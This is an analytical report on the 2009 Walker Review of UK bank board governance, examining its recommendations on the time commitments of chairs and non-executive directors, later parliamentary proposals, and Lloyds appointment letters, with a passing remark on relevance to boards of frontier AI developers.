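# The Walker Review's time and advice recommendations for UK bank boards, and their fit for AI developers

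## Why UK bank boards were reviewed in 2009, and how they work

The Walker Review was an independent study, for the UK government, of how the boards of British banks oversee the people who run them. Sir David Walker, a banker and former Bank of England director, led it in 2009, after the state had rescued several of the country's largest banks. He published a consultation paper on 16 July and his final recommendations, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), on 26 November. Several of the recommendations concern time and information from people other than the managers, both of which part-time directors easily run short of. Directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may run short of both too, so the banking experience has some relevance outside finance.

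### The rescues and the commission

In September 2007, it became public that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender struggling to borrow in the money markets, had asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government guaranteed their deposits, according to a timeline by the ONS, the UK's statistics office. More rescues followed in 2008. The state nationalised Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, and bought large stakes in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds Banking Group (Mor, 2018, *Bank rescues of 2007-09*). Lloyds had by then taken over another failing bank, HBOS.

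Estimates of the support depend on what is counted. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system*, published in December 2009, put share purchases, guarantees, insurance and loans at £850 billion, and judged the support justified given what the collapse of a major bank would have cost. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the bank regulator, also counted collateral swaps and put the total at nearly £1.3 trillion, or 90 per cent of GDP, a figure cited in Barker's *The Walker Review of corporate governance*, an assessment for the Institute of Directors. Both totals include guarantees and insurance, so neither measures what taxpayers eventually lost.

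In February 2009 the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, asked Walker to examine the governance of the banks. The review was to cover risk management at board level, including the effect of pay; the skills, experience and independence of directors; the work of board committees; the role of large shareholders; and how UK practice compared with that abroad. The government later extended it to other financial institutions. More than 180 organisations and individuals sent written comments on the July draft. Two officials, on loan from the FSA and the Treasury, assisted Walker, but he described the process as independent and the conclusions as his own.

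In *Banking Crisis* (2009), the House of Commons Treasury Committee said it was "not convinced" that Walker, with such close links to the City of London, was the ideal person to lead the review. He had chaired Morgan Stanley International, still advised it, and had once been deputy chairman of Lloyds TSB. Lord Myners, the financial services minister, told the committee that Walker "does not pull his punches".

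### How a UK bank board works

UK companies normally have a unitary board, where the executives who manage the company sit with non-executive directors, who do not manage it. All directors have the same legal duties. Under the Companies Act 2006, these include promoting the success of the company, exercising independent judgement, and using reasonable care, skill and diligence. A part-time non-executive therefore faces the same legal liabilities as an executive who runs the business every day, although the law takes each director's knowledge and experience into account.

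Some continental countries instead use two tiers, with a supervisory board that meets separately from the managers and can block their proposals. Walker considered and rejected that model. It seemed to him that supervisory boards did not get information as good or as timely as UK non-executives expect, and that their members lose the chance to argue a question through with the executives. Banks in Germany, Switzerland and the Benelux countries also had not come through the crisis well enough to justify adopting the model.

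On a unitary board, the chief executive leads the management team, which proposes strategy and carries it out. The chair leads the board, sets its agenda, makes sure directors get accurate information in time, and encourages the non-executives to contribute. At large UK banks the chair is normally a non-executive and a different person from the chief executive, though HSBC had an executive chairman in 2009. The non-executives make sure the management team is capable, join in the board's decisions, and monitor how the executives implement them. They also set executive pay and can remove an executive. One of them, the senior independent director, assesses the chair and speaks to shareholders when the chair cannot.

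Deloitte, working for Walker, found that the median UK-listed bank had 16 directors in 2007/08, up from 15 five years earlier. Over the same period, the average across the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies listed in London, fell from 11 to 10. Many of the people Walker consulted favoured 10 to 12 directors because each has less chance to contribute on a larger board, but he left the number to the banks.

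Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. An audit committee checks the accounts and internal controls, a remuneration committee sets pay policy, and a nomination committee handles appointments. Many banks had also left risk to the audit committee. Walker thought this unwise because audit committees mostly review whether managers followed agreed policy, while the worst losses had come from risks that boards had not focused on. He wanted a separate board risk committee, with a non-executive chair and a non-executive majority, to advise on the bank's current risks and how much risk it should take in future. The chief risk officer, the executive who oversees risk across the firm independently of its business units, would always attend.

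Responding to the July draft, Barker thought this too prescriptive even for large banks, and feared that in most other companies a risk committee would weaken the main board's own attention to risk. Walker partly accommodated these objections in the final text. He limited the recommendation to large banks and life insurers, and repeated that the committee only advises and the whole board stays responsible.

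### Comply or explain

Most of these arrangements came from the Combined Code on Corporate Governance rather than statute. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintained the Code, which consisted of main principles and more detailed provisions. The FSA's listing rules required UK companies with a premium listing in London to report each year on how they had applied the main principles. For each detailed provision, a company could either comply or state that it had not complied and give its reasons. Shareholders could then question the board or vote against it.

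The system's weakness is that it depends on somebody reading the explanations. The FSA's listing staff checked only that a company had published one, not whether it was any good, and research by Grant Thornton for Walker found that the quality varied. Boards complained that some investors treated every departure as an offence, which turned the rule into "comply or else". Walker still kept the system, arguing that statute produces box-ticking and adapts slowly, while directors feel some ownership of a code they can help to change. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* still allows companies to depart from provisions if their explanations give some insight into why.

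Walker's recommendations were therefore not binding when he published them. He offered them as best practice, and most depended on the FRC or the FSA to adopt them.

### What went wrong in the boardroom

The Treasury Committee concluded on 15 May 2009, two months before Walker's draft, that too many non-executives had behaved as members of a "cosy club" and had failed to check the executives. The MPs said this happened because directors spent too little time on the job, too many of them lacked banking or financial experience, and banks recruited from too narrow a circle.

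The MPs' evidence on time was mostly a list of the other jobs that non-executives held. One non-executive at Lloyds was also chief executive of United Utilities, a FTSE 100 company. Another chaired British American Tobacco and sat on the boards of Rio Tinto and Marks & Spencer. John McFall, the committee's chair, said in UK Parliament's *Report calls for overhaul of City bonus culture* (2009) that such people "simply cannot" have had time for proper oversight. Lord Turner, the chair of the FSA and a former bank non-executive, testified that doing the job professionally took "a hell of a lot of time". The MPs suggested a comply-or-explain rule under which directors with more than a certain number of posts would have to say publicly how they would manage.

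This makes it plausible that some directors were overstretched. It does not establish that overstretched boards lost more money, because the MPs did not compare directors' hours at failed banks with those at banks that survived. Two of the MPs' most senior witnesses, Turner and the Governor of the Bank of England, were also sceptical that better non-executives would have prevented the crisis. Turner expected more from tougher rules on capital and liquidity.

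The testimony on expertise was mixed. Turner said the major banks had for some time had directors with relevant technical skills. Lord Stevenson, the former chair of HBOS, pointed out that his board had included a former treasurer of Bank of America and a long-serving finance director of the insurer Legal & General. Walker partly agreed. He thought some failed boards had lacked financial experience, and he wanted more of it in future, but several of the banks in deepest trouble had had plenty. Their other non-executives may even have been falsely reassured by having experts on the board.

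His own diagnosis was that the main failings "related much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation". A board should take a major decision in four steps:

1. The executives present a proposal.
2. The board challenges it in a disciplined way.
3. The board decides.
4. The executives carry out the decision with the board's full support.

Walker concluded that many boards had skipped the second step, challenge, for several reasons. A non-executive facing a complex product may struggle to frame the right question. Colleagues may see a challenge as disloyal and mistake silence for agreement. A chief executive with years of success is harder to question, but also most needs questioning. Walker gave the chair responsibility for breaking this pattern.

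A director who has read the papers and talked to staff is better placed to ask useful questions, so Walker called for non-executives as a group to commit materially more time. He did not think this would be enough by itself, and warned that a board could follow every procedure and still govern badly under a weak chair.

Walker's main argument for this diagnosis was that banks in the same country and markets, under the same regulator, had ended up with "massively different outcomes", which only differences in how they were run could fully explain. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the non-executives and how much to the executives or the type of business each bank did. He acknowledged that academic research on what non-executives contribute gave him little to go on, so he relied on recent cases in which banks with long-entrenched executives and little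 outside input seemed to have fared worse. His diagnosis is believable, but it rests on an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than on measurement.

### Why banks, and how much reform could do

Walker asked more of bank boards than of other boards because a bank's failure can cost taxpayers as well as shareholders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. In the crisis, taxpayers covered the losses beyond that, and their liability appeared to have no limit. Banks also borrow far more against their own capital than other companies do. They depend on their depositors' trust, and losing it can destroy a bank, whereas a consumer brand can survive a scandal.

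The same facts create a difficulty for his remedy, because shareholders who keep the gains from risk and pass on the worst of the losses may want the risk. Walker conceded that some bank shareholders and boards may have made "an entirely rational calculation" in borrowing as much as the regulator would accept. A diligent, well-informed board that answers to those shareholders might understand a gamble and still take it. Some respondents therefore asked him to widen directors' duties to cover depositors or taxpayers, or to create a non-executive director for the public interest. He refused, arguing that boards needed to concentrate on their existing duties and that shareholders and the public shared at least an interest in avoiding collapse. Where their interests differed, he looked to regulation. He wrote that if public policy ever again tolerated short-term risk-taking on very high leverage,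 it would be unrealistic to rely on governance alone to stop it.

Walker said that better governance could not guarantee that the crisis would never recur, but would make a repeat "materially less likely", though he did not say by how much. He also doubted that stronger governance law could have prevented the part of the failure that came from a general inability to foresee extreme events, such as the sudden closure of the wholesale markets that banks relied on for funding.

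Walker aimed his main recommendations at FTSE 100 banks and life insurers, and expected other financial firms to apply many of them in proportion to their risks. Six deal with time and advice:

- **Recommendation 2:** boards should give non-executives dedicated support on matters where they need advice beyond the normal board process.
- **Recommendation 3:** non-executives as a group should give more time than in the past, with several at a major bank committing at least 30 to 36 days a year.
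- **Recommendation 7:** the chair of a major bank should probably give it around two-thirds of his or her time, and put it first when the need arises.
- **Recommendation 25:** the board risk committee should be attentive to the value that outside input might add to its work.
- **Recommendation 26:** before a major acquisition or disposal, the committee should see that the board gets a due diligence appraisal, which should draw on independent external advice where appropriate and available.
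- **Recommendation 27:** the annual risk report should disclose, among other things, whether the committee took external advice and from whom.

Walker did not ask for full-time non-executives in any of these, and he left it to directors to decide when they needed outside advice.

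## The chair's time: about two-thirds of a working year

Walker gave the chair most of the responsibility for getting directors to challenge the executives. In Recommendation 7 he estimated that this would probably take around two-thirds of the chair's working time at a major bank. He said half-time or less had been normal until then. Many respondents thought the figure too rigid, and one feared that a chair who was in the bank so often would start to run it. Four years later a parliamentary inquiry thought two-thirds was too little.

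### From a floor to an estimate

The July draft of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* set the chair's time commitment at "probably not less than two-thirds" for any bank or other financial institution. The final version in November changed this to "probably around two-thirds" and applied it only to major banks. Walker now expected proportionately less from the chair of a smaller or less complex bank, an insurer or a fund manager, but gave no figure.

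He changed the scope because many respondents had said the draft would be overly prescriptive if it applied to every financial firm. The complaint was fair, since his argument in July had been about major banks and the draft recommendation went beyond them. His explanation does not cover the change from "not less than" to "around", which matters more at the largest banks. A chair who gave 60 per cent of the year would have fallen short of the July wording but could reasonably claim to meet the November one. He may only have been tidying the wording, because the supporting text in both versions refers to "something like a two-thirds time commitment".

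The two-thirds figure applied to ordinary years. Walker kept the rule for emergencies unchanged. The chair and the bank were to agree from the outset that the bank would come before any other business commitment if the need arose.

The emergency rule probably restricts a chair's choice of other posts more than the two-thirds figure does. The chief executive of another company cannot promise to drop that job at a week's notice. The chair of a second financial company could make the promise but might be unable to keep it, because a financial crisis tends to hit many firms at once. A board seat at a manufacturer or a museum causes less trouble. Walker did not list compatible posts, and wrote only that the role would leave "little time for other business activity".

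### Converting the fraction into days

Walker stated the other non-executives' commitment in days and the chair's as a fraction, so comparing them means converting the chair's to days. A year has about 260 weekdays, or about 225 working days after eight public holidays and a little over five weeks of leave. Two-thirds of that is 150 days, or between three and three and a half days in each working week.

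Chairs had normally worked half-time or less, which is at most 112 days a year, so Walker's 150 days was at least a third more. It was also four to five times the 30 to 36 days he wanted from several of the other non-executives. That difference is large enough to change the role. In 36 days, a non-executive can read the papers, attend the meetings and visit parts of the business, while a chair with 150 days can also follow a problem from week to week and talk to the people working on it before it reaches the board.

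A chair who gives the bank two-thirds of a working year still has about 75 days left. In principle, that is enough for two more non-executive posts that each take as much time as a seat on a major bank's board, which is more outside activity than the phrase "little time" suggests. In a crisis, the chair would have none of those days free.

### What the chair was supposed to do with the time

Walker justified the two-thirds figure in the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* by listing the duties involved in leading a large bank's board. He judged that nobody was likely to carry them out satisfactorily in less time, even in a normal year.

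Much of the chair's time would go into preparing for meetings. Walker thought that process often took up too much of a board's time, and he wanted chairs to protect time for substance. Board papers should help directors discuss alternative approaches, so somebody has to read them before they go out and send back those that offer a single proposal for approval. Non-executives should also have more chances to talk without the executives present, so that they can share their thinking and develop other views. Walker expected this to require more meetings before and after the main board meetings.

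Walker made the chair responsible for the directors as well as the agenda. The chair would review each non-executive's personal induction and training programme with them every year. The chair was also to be readier than in the past to ask a director who no longer contributed to stand down, if necessary before the end of a term. The board would evaluate its own performance, with outside help every second or third year, and the chair would sign the published account. Walker thought the chair could not delegate responsibility for the board's culture, including whether directors felt free to disagree.

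The chair's most delicate duty was managing the relationship with the chief executive. Walker wanted mutual respect and support between them, but warned that the other non-executives could be isolated if the two became uncritically close, and that one or both might have to leave if they were always in conflict. A chief executive whom nobody could challenge any longer, perhaps after some early success, would be "a major source of risk" and would probably have to go. Walker thought that decision was ultimately the chair's, though the board would need to support it.

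To this he added particular involvement in setting the bank's risk strategy and regular contact with its major shareholders.

These duties plausibly take more than half of the chair's time, but it is less clear why they would take two-thirds rather than 55 or 80 per cent. Walker did not divide the time among the duties, so readers cannot check the total by adding up the parts.

Walker also wanted a chair with both proven board leadership and financial industry experience, but admitted that banks would rarely find both in one person. A board that had to choose should give particular weight to leadership, because an intensive induction could teach a capable outsider about banking fairly quickly, whereas a bank should not have a chair who was "learning leadership on the job". An outsider would therefore spend a good part of the first year's 150 days learning about banking, which is another reason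 to require that much time.

Walker intended boards to use the job specification when recruiting and to include it in the letter of appointment. The FSA could refer to it when deciding whether to approve a candidate, and shareholders could compare it with what they saw.

### Paying for it

A bank that asks for a third more time will usually have to pay for it. Walker expected "significant upward adjustments" in the pay of chairs and other non-executives, partly because of the extra hours. He also cited scarcity, since good people were already hard to find and the job had become more demanding and left less room for other directorships. He thought it understandable that boards had been very cautious about raising these fees after the crisis, but believed good directors would need better recognition in future.

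Walker left the amount of the chair's pay to each bank. The senior independent director and the chair of the remuneration committee would oversee the process, and the non-executives would decide, using outside comparisons and some input from the chief executive. Consulting the chief executive is a little awkward, because the chair is supposed to judge the chief executive and perhaps remove them.

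Walker was firmer about the form of payment. He saw no case for departing from the usual flat fee, which does not vary with the bank's results, because the chair has to lead the bank through good and bad years without being "overly influenced by short-term developments". A chair on a profit-related bonus would have had a personal reason to welcome the kind of growth the board was meant to question.

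The flat fee still leaves some financial pressure. Someone who gives two-thirds of their time to one bank probably gets most of their fee income from it, and may be slower to resign over a disagreement than someone with four smaller posts. Walker's proposal that shareholders elect the chair every year partly addresses this. It gives the chair a reason to consider shareholders' opinions as well as colleagues', but it does nothing for depositors or taxpayers.

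### Would the chair become a second chief executive?

The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in the London market, made two objections to the July draft. It wanted companies to interpret the recommendation flexibly according to their size and complexity, and Walker largely conceded this. It also warned that a chair who spent much more time in the role might become too dominant, "almost acting in an executive capacity", and that governance would suffer.

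The worry is reasonable. Non-executives are valuable partly because they did not make the decisions they review. A chair who spends three days a week in the bank will hear about problems early and form opinions on how to solve them. Staff may start taking questions to the chair when they don't like the chief executive's answers. After a year or two, the chair would be leading the board's review of decisions he or she had helped to make, and the chief executive, now with a rival, would find it harder to run the bank.

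Walker replied that the chair of a major bank would have no executive role and "should not compromise or interfere with" the chief executive's ability to carry out the agreed strategy. He had written much the same in July, before the association commented, so his reply added no new argument. He did not explain why a chair with the time, knowledge and authority to interfere would refrain.

His position is also in some tension with another part of the July draft, where he rejected a suggestion that one or more non-executives work full-time with no executive duties. He thought it would be difficult to be full-time and still non-executive and, more seriously, that such a person's constant presence and challenge might impede the executives. This is close to the association's objection to his own proposal for the chair. The two positions can be reconciled, because there is only one chair, the role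 already carries authority over the board, and spending a third of the year elsewhere preserves some distance. But if full-time is too much and half-time is too little, the difference is one of degree, and Walker offered no test for when a chair was spending too much time in the role.

Walker's scheme offers better protection through the senior independent director, who would also hear the other non-executives' concerns. In the July draft, Walker expected this director to step in when the chair and chief executive were at odds, and also when they were so close that other directors felt unable to speak. He acknowledged that doing this properly would probably involve "sensitivities that cannot and should not be shirked". The arrangement depends on the senior independent director's willingness to confront the chair, despite being part-time and spending far fewer days in the bank.

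A chair can be assertive without acting as an executive. Euromoney's *The rise of the activist chairman* describes bank chairs, often with long experience of the industry, who were pressing chief executives to give up unrealistic ambitions. Its example is the American bank Citigroup, whose chief executive resigned in October 2012. The chair, Michael O'Neill, had a succession plan ready. Replacing a chief executive is part of a non-executive's job, and Walker had explicitly given chairs the leading part in it. The association was concerned about what a chair does during the rest of the year.

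Barclays, which Walker himself chaired from 2012, is a closer test. He handed over to John McFarlane in April 2015. That July, within three months of the handover, the board removed the chief executive, Antony Jenkins, and McFarlane ran the bank as executive chairman until a new chief executive, Jes Staley, started in December.

The board changed McFarlane's role openly and for a limited period, because there was no chief executive, whereas the association had feared a gradual drift. A chair who knows the bank and can set aside other commitments is useful at such a moment, which is roughly what Walker's emergency rule was for. But for nearly five months the person leading the board's challenge to management was also leading management, so the senior independent director and the other non-executives had to supply most of the independence. We can't tell from this episode whether long hours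 cause chairs to take over, because a half-time chair with McFarlane's experience might have done the same.

### The proposal for a full-time chair

In 2012, after bank staff had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. Its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, recommended that "a full-time Chairman should be the norm" at a major financial institution. It also recommended that the chair of a large bank should usually hold no other large commercial post, executive or non-executive.

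The members gave three reasons. First, they had received no evidence that chairs who worked two-thirds of the time had "gone native", meaning come to see things as the managers did, and they believed people might have overstated this danger with a full-time chair. Second, they thought a partly disengaged chair was likely to be the greater risk. Third, they expected chairs to be more accountable, and to feel more personally responsible, if they worked nearly full-time.

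The last reason relates to the inquiry members' main complaint, that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The members wanted regulators to hold named people, including chairs, responsible for specific parts of a bank's conduct. Even if the extra days didn't improve any decisions, a full-time chair couldn't claim to have been busy with another large job when things went wrong.

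The argument about going native is weaker. Two-thirds had been the recommended level for less than four years, and outsiders would find it hard to see a chair being slowly absorbed into management. The argument also addresses a different worry from the underwriters', who feared that the chair would become a second chief executive and compete with the existing one. A chair who has gone native agrees with the chief executive too readily. More time in the bank could lead to either fault, and evidence that chairs have avoided one is little reason to think they have avoided the other.

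It makes sense that the members worried more about chairs who do too little, given the failures they had studied. They found weak chairs who were too close to their chief executives and had become "cheerleaders" for them, and boards that had failed to control overly dominant chief executives.

The findings of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also give a reason for caution about any rule on hours. The Commission reported governance failures at banks whose non-executives gave very different amounts of time, and at banks that had come close to best practice on paper. Its members warned that enthusiasts tend to overestimate their favourite governance reform, and wrote that structural or procedural changes to boards "would not have prevented the last crisis". They defended their proposals, including a full-time chair, as a package that might change how boards behaved.

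Other parts of the package would have taken up some of the extra time. Chairs were to meet the head of each board committee every year, outside the committee meetings they attended, and to oversee how the bank's standards of conduct reached the rest of the organisation. The members also preferred the chair to be the director responsible for whistleblowing procedures, a duty that could include approving decisions about the pay, role or discipline of staff who had reported wrongdoing.

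The members also proposed stronger checks on the chair. Each year the senior independent director would assess whether the chair had become too close to the chief executive, and would explain to the regulators how he or she had judged the chair's performance. The members asked the FRC to examine whether the senior independent director should lead the nomination committee instead of the chair. A chair who controls nominations can choose the people meant to restrain him or her, so this change would matter more with a full-time chair than with a half-time one.

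The table compares the expectations for the chair of a major bank, using a working year of 225 days.

| | Share of working time | Days a year | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal before the crisis, according to Walker | Half or less | Up to about 112 | More room for other directorships |
| Walker's draft, July 2009 | Probably at least two-thirds | At least 150 | Little time for them; the bank has priority in an emergency |
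| Walker's final text, November 2009 | Probably around two-thirds | About 150 | Little time for them; the bank has priority in an emergency |
| Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, June 2013 | Full-time as the norm | About 225 | Usually no other large commercial post |

### How the government and the regulators answered

The government replied within a month in HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013). Ministers accepted all the recommendations they called principal, but took no position on whether the chair should be full-time. They supported giving the chair's office enough resources "to avoid the risk of CEOs trying to run chairs", the opposite of what the underwriters had feared.

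On time commitments, ministers pointed to existing and forthcoming rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which had taken over supervising banks' safety from the FSA that April, already required a bank's directors to commit sufficient time. A new European Union directive, CRD4, would strictly limit how many directorships each could hold. Ministers asked the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the new conduct regulator, to consider any further measures while they designed the new rules on personal responsibility.

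These rules require less than the proposal would have. The bank and its supervisor decide how much time is "sufficient", and the limit on directorships doesn't restrict how many days each post takes. A chair could stay within the limit and still spend a large part of the year on one demanding job elsewhere.

The Bank of England (2013), the PRA's parent, answered in October. It agreed with the intentions behind the governance proposals and promised to consult on them "as appropriate" in 2014. In an annex, it listed the full-time chair among the recommendations it intended to meet, subject to consultation, legislation or other conditions. But the same entry also covered the chair's new responsibilities and the yearly assessment by the senior independent director, so the Bank had not endorsed full-time chairs in particular. The main text discussed strengthening the chair's leadership and did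 not mention hours.

The FRC (2013) responded two days after the inquiry's report came out and agreed that boards needed informed and constructive challenge from non-executives. But its code covered retailers and mining companies as well as banks, and the FRC would propose changes only for problems relevant to all of them, and only on good evidence. A full-time chair was a remedy for very large banks, so it was never likely to come about through a change to the general code.

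### What would count as compliance

By 2013 Walker's figure seems to have become the accepted standard at large banks. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards discussed the effect of "a two-thirds time commitment" on the chairs of major banks as if they already worked on that basis, and the debate was about whether to go further. Walker had described half-time or less in 2009, so this was a considerable change in four years. The Commission's discussion is evidence of what banks and their critics expected of a chair, but not of how many days chairs worked.

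The letter of appointment records how much time the chair promised at the start, usually with an ordinary year in mind. The chair's other posts are more informative, because they limit how much time is left for the bank. A chair whose outside roles take 100 days a year has only about 125 left, which is less than two-thirds of a normal working year. But the absence of other posts proves little, since the chair may spend free time on things other than directorships.

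Fees are harder to interpret. If a bank raised its chair's time from half to two-thirds at the same daily rate, the fee would rise by a third. A larger rise might mean that the chair was working even more days, or that the bank had paid extra because candidates were scarce or the job carried more personal risk. Walker expected scarcity to push fees up, so a higher fee is weak evidence of longer hours.

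Any comparison of chairs' time before and after the reform also depends on the starting year. Walker wrote that the chair's role had already grown in "the exceptional circumstances of the last two years". A chair appointed half-time may have worked nearly every day in the autumn of 2008, and a successor appointed for two-thirds of the working year may have worked fewer days in a quiet year. Comparing their diaries would make the reform appear to have reduced the chair's time, even though the time specified in their letters of appointment had increased. A fair test would compare days worked in ordinary years and separately examine how quickly each chair could drop other commitments when the bank was in trouble.

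## Non-executive directors' days: from about 25 to 30–36 a year

Walker softened his recommendation for the other non-executives more than the one for the chair. In July 2009 he wanted every non-executive of a major bank to commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. By November he wanted that from "several" of them, and asked only that the group as a whole give more time than before. Lloyds has since put numbers of this size in its letters of appointment, while NatWest's letters don't specify a number.

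### The baseline

In the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker wrote that the typical non-executive of a major UK financial institution spent around 25 days a year on the role in normal times. He excluded the previous two years, when many had worked far more because of the crisis. He introduced the figure with "appears to be" and cited no survey, so it is probably an estimate from the people he consulted. He proposed 30 to 36 days, which would raise the commitment from about two days a month to between two and a half and three.

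Walker wanted the increase mainly because of committee work. Audit committees needed to work more intensively, and he was proposing a separate risk committee, which would also need members. He thought the extra load would fall most heavily on the committee chairs and perhaps the senior independent director. But he also wanted every non-executive to spend time with executives inside the business to learn how it worked, on top of the "substantial time" spent reading papers before each meeting.

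### What changed between July and November

In the July draft of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker wanted major banks to write a minimum of 30 to 36 days a year into every non-executive director's letter of appointment. He wrote "a minimum of, say, 30 to 36 days" in the supporting text, which suggests that he didn't calculate the figure from a list of tasks. A minimum expressed as a range is also awkward to apply, because a director who promises 31 days meets the lower number but not the upper one.

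The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to the regulator, supported a minimum of 30 days a year in its response to *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*. The panel also wanted the FSA to expect the same of its own non-executives, and understood that the FSA already warned new board members to expect 35 days.

The critics were more numerous, or at least more vocal. The lawyer Stuart Pickford wrote in *Walker* (2009) that many people had found the July minimum too prescriptive. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, agreed that directors should give more time but thought each director, and ultimately the chair, should decide how much. It saw "no need for a prescriptive minimum number of days" in offer letters.

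The Institute of Chartered Secretaries and Administrators, a professional body for company secretaries, worried that companies would be less willing to let their executives join a bank's board if the role took 36 days a year. It feared that banks would then lose non-executives who were still running large businesses. Other respondents made a similar point about directors who live abroad. Walker accepted that neither group was likely to be able to give much more time, and that a major bank might benefit from having both.

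The objection has some merit, since a director's other job often provides the experience the bank wants. But accepting it would also protect the directors MPs had complained about, such as the Lloyds non-executive who ran United Utilities. Neither the MPs nor Walker's respondents had evidence of what such directors contributed in the boardroom.

In November Walker kept the recommendation of 30 to 36 days, but only for "several" non-executives on a major bank's board. A director who couldn't give that much time could agree on a smaller figure, which the letter of appointment would state. He also limited the call for more time to FTSE 100 banks and life insurers.

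One of the November changes made the recommendation stricter by letting shareholders see the terms of the letters on request, which Walker had not asked for in July. If three of a bank's directors were committed to 15 days a year each, the bank would have to tell any shareholder who asked.

At the time, The Independent's *Walker warns banks* reported that Walker had "backed down" on a minimum for all non-executives, but that most would still have to commit 30 to 36 days. The new wording was "several" rather than "most", and "several" could mean three or four out of ten.

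### The effect on a board of ten

How much this matters depends on how many directors "several" means. The table is based on a board with ten non-executives besides the chair, and on the assumption that any who don't move to 30–36 days stay at 25.

| Non-executives giving 30–36 days | Total days a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | None |
| Three | 265–283 | 6–13% |
| Five | 275–305 | 10–22% |
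| All ten | 300–360 | 20–44% |

The July draft would have given the board at least 50 more days of non-executive directors' time, but a bank could add 15 under the November version and reasonably claim to have complied.

The increase would disappear if five directors gave 30 days and the other five, chosen for their important jobs elsewhere, gave 20, because the total would again be 250. Walker guarded against this by asking for more time from the group overall, but he set no total. To check for an increase, a shareholder would have to add up the days in all ten letters and know the total from before the reform.

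A chair who goes from half-time to two-thirds adds about 38 days a year, while five directors who each go from 25 days to 30 add only 25 between them. On a board like that, most of the additional oversight would come from the chair.

Walker argued in his defence that a board's output mattered more than the time put in. He wanted boards to spend less time on process and more on the largest questions, and he encouraged them to keep good directors beyond the usual nine years so that experience would build up. He also warned that the FSA's tougher supervision would take up more of the non-executives' time, so some of the extra days would go to dealing with the regulator. His point about output is sensible, but shareholders can read the number of days in a director's letter of appointment, while they can't see a board's output until years later, if at all.

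### What a director can do in 33 days

Walker did not divide the 30 to 36 days among tasks. The following budget uses the midpoint, 33 days, and assumes that:

- the board meets eight times a year for a day, and each set of papers takes a day to read;
- the director sits on two committees that each meet five times a year, with half a day for the meeting and half a day for the papers.

| Activity | Days |
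|---|---|
| Board meetings | 8 |
| Reading board papers | 8 |
| Strategy meeting (two days) and annual general meeting | 3 |
| Committee meetings | 5 |
| Reading committee papers | 5 |
| Training | 2 |
| Visits to the business | 2 |
| **Total** | **33** |

These assumptions are probably low for a large bank. Barclays' (2024) terms of reference for its audit committee require at least four meetings a year, with no maximum. If the board papers took two days to read instead of one, the total would be 41 days.

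The recruitment firm Green Park published a similar time budget for non-executives at Aster, a housing group. It totals 34 days, with eight for board meetings, two for strategy, ten for preparation, two for training and twelve for two committees. If a housing group needs 34 days from an ordinary director, Walker's 30 to 36 looks modest for a bank with a trading floor and operations in dozens of countries.

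Meetings take 16 of the 33 days budgeted for a bank director, which leaves 17 for reading, training and visits. A director on 25 days with the same meetings would have only nine. The best argument for Walker's increase is that about a third more days would nearly double the time available for understanding the business.

The argument only works if the number of meetings stays the same, but Walker was adding a committee. In *Non executive director appointment*, the Lloyds chair, Sir Winfried Bischoff (2013), allowed a new director five to eight days a year to sit on the risk committee. A director who joined such a committee on top of two others could spend nearly all of the extra eight days on it and know the rest of the bank no better than before.

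### The full-time non-executive

Although 33 days a year leaves only two for visiting the business, Walker rejected making the job full-time. He argued in July that full-time work would be too hard to combine with a non-executive role and too likely to obstruct the executives, and he repeated the paragraph in November.

Walker didn't explain why the role would be so hard. Internal auditors and the chief risk officer work full-time in a bank without running it, but they don't vote on its strategy. A full-time non-executive director would, and that poses the same kind of threat to independence as a chair who is in the bank three days a week, but a larger one.

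Whether a full-time director would obstruct the executives depends on when he or she asks questions. Walker wanted directors to challenge proposals before the board decided, and someone in the building every day might find it hard to stop once it had. But Walker also wanted boards to challenge existing business when market conditions changed, and a full-time director would notice such changes sooner. A bank could remove much of the danger by letting the director see any document and talk to any employee, but not give instructions. Walker did not discuss this option, and he cited no bank where a full-time non-executive had obstructed the executives.

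He could have made a better case from his own point that financial experts on a board may falsely reassure their colleagues. Directors who spent 33 days a year at the bank would be at least as tempted to defer to a colleague who spent 225 days there. The full-time director might know much more, but the others might read the papers less carefully, and the board as a whole might challenge the executives no better.

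None of these arguments rules out 60 or 100 days a year. Walker rejected a full-time commitment but did not consider anything between 36 days and full-time for an ordinary non-executive.

### What Lloyds and NatWest put in their letters

Walker wanted letters of appointment to state the expected days. Less than three months after his final report, Lloyds Banking Group estimated in one such letter, *Non executive director appointment* (2010), that a new director, David Roberts, would need 34 days a year: 20 for the board, eight for the audit committee and six for the remuneration committee.

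This was within Walker's range only because of the committees. It doesn't prove that Lloyds had started to ask for more time, because a director with two committee seats may have given about as much before the crisis. Walker's 25 days was an estimate for the typical director, and the review doesn't give separate figures for directors with and without committee seats.

The table compares this letter with Bischoff's 2013 letter to a new audit committee chair and with Lloyds Banking Group's (2024) letter to Nathan Bostock. The last column excludes another 30 to 35 days and £191,170 for chairing a subsidiary, Lloyds Bank Corporate Markets.

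| | 2010 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee roles | Member of audit and remuneration | Chair of audit, member of risk | Member of audit and risk |
| Days for the board | 20 | 20–24 | 25–28 |
| Days for committees | 14 | 20–26 | 10–12 |
| Total days | 34 | 40–50 | 35–40 |
| Base fee | £65,000 | £65,000 | £89,500 |
| Committee fees | £45,000 | £65,000 | £68,600 |
| Total fee | £110,000 | £130,000 | £158,100 |
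| Fee per day | About £3,200 | £2,600–£3,250 | £3,950–£4,500 |

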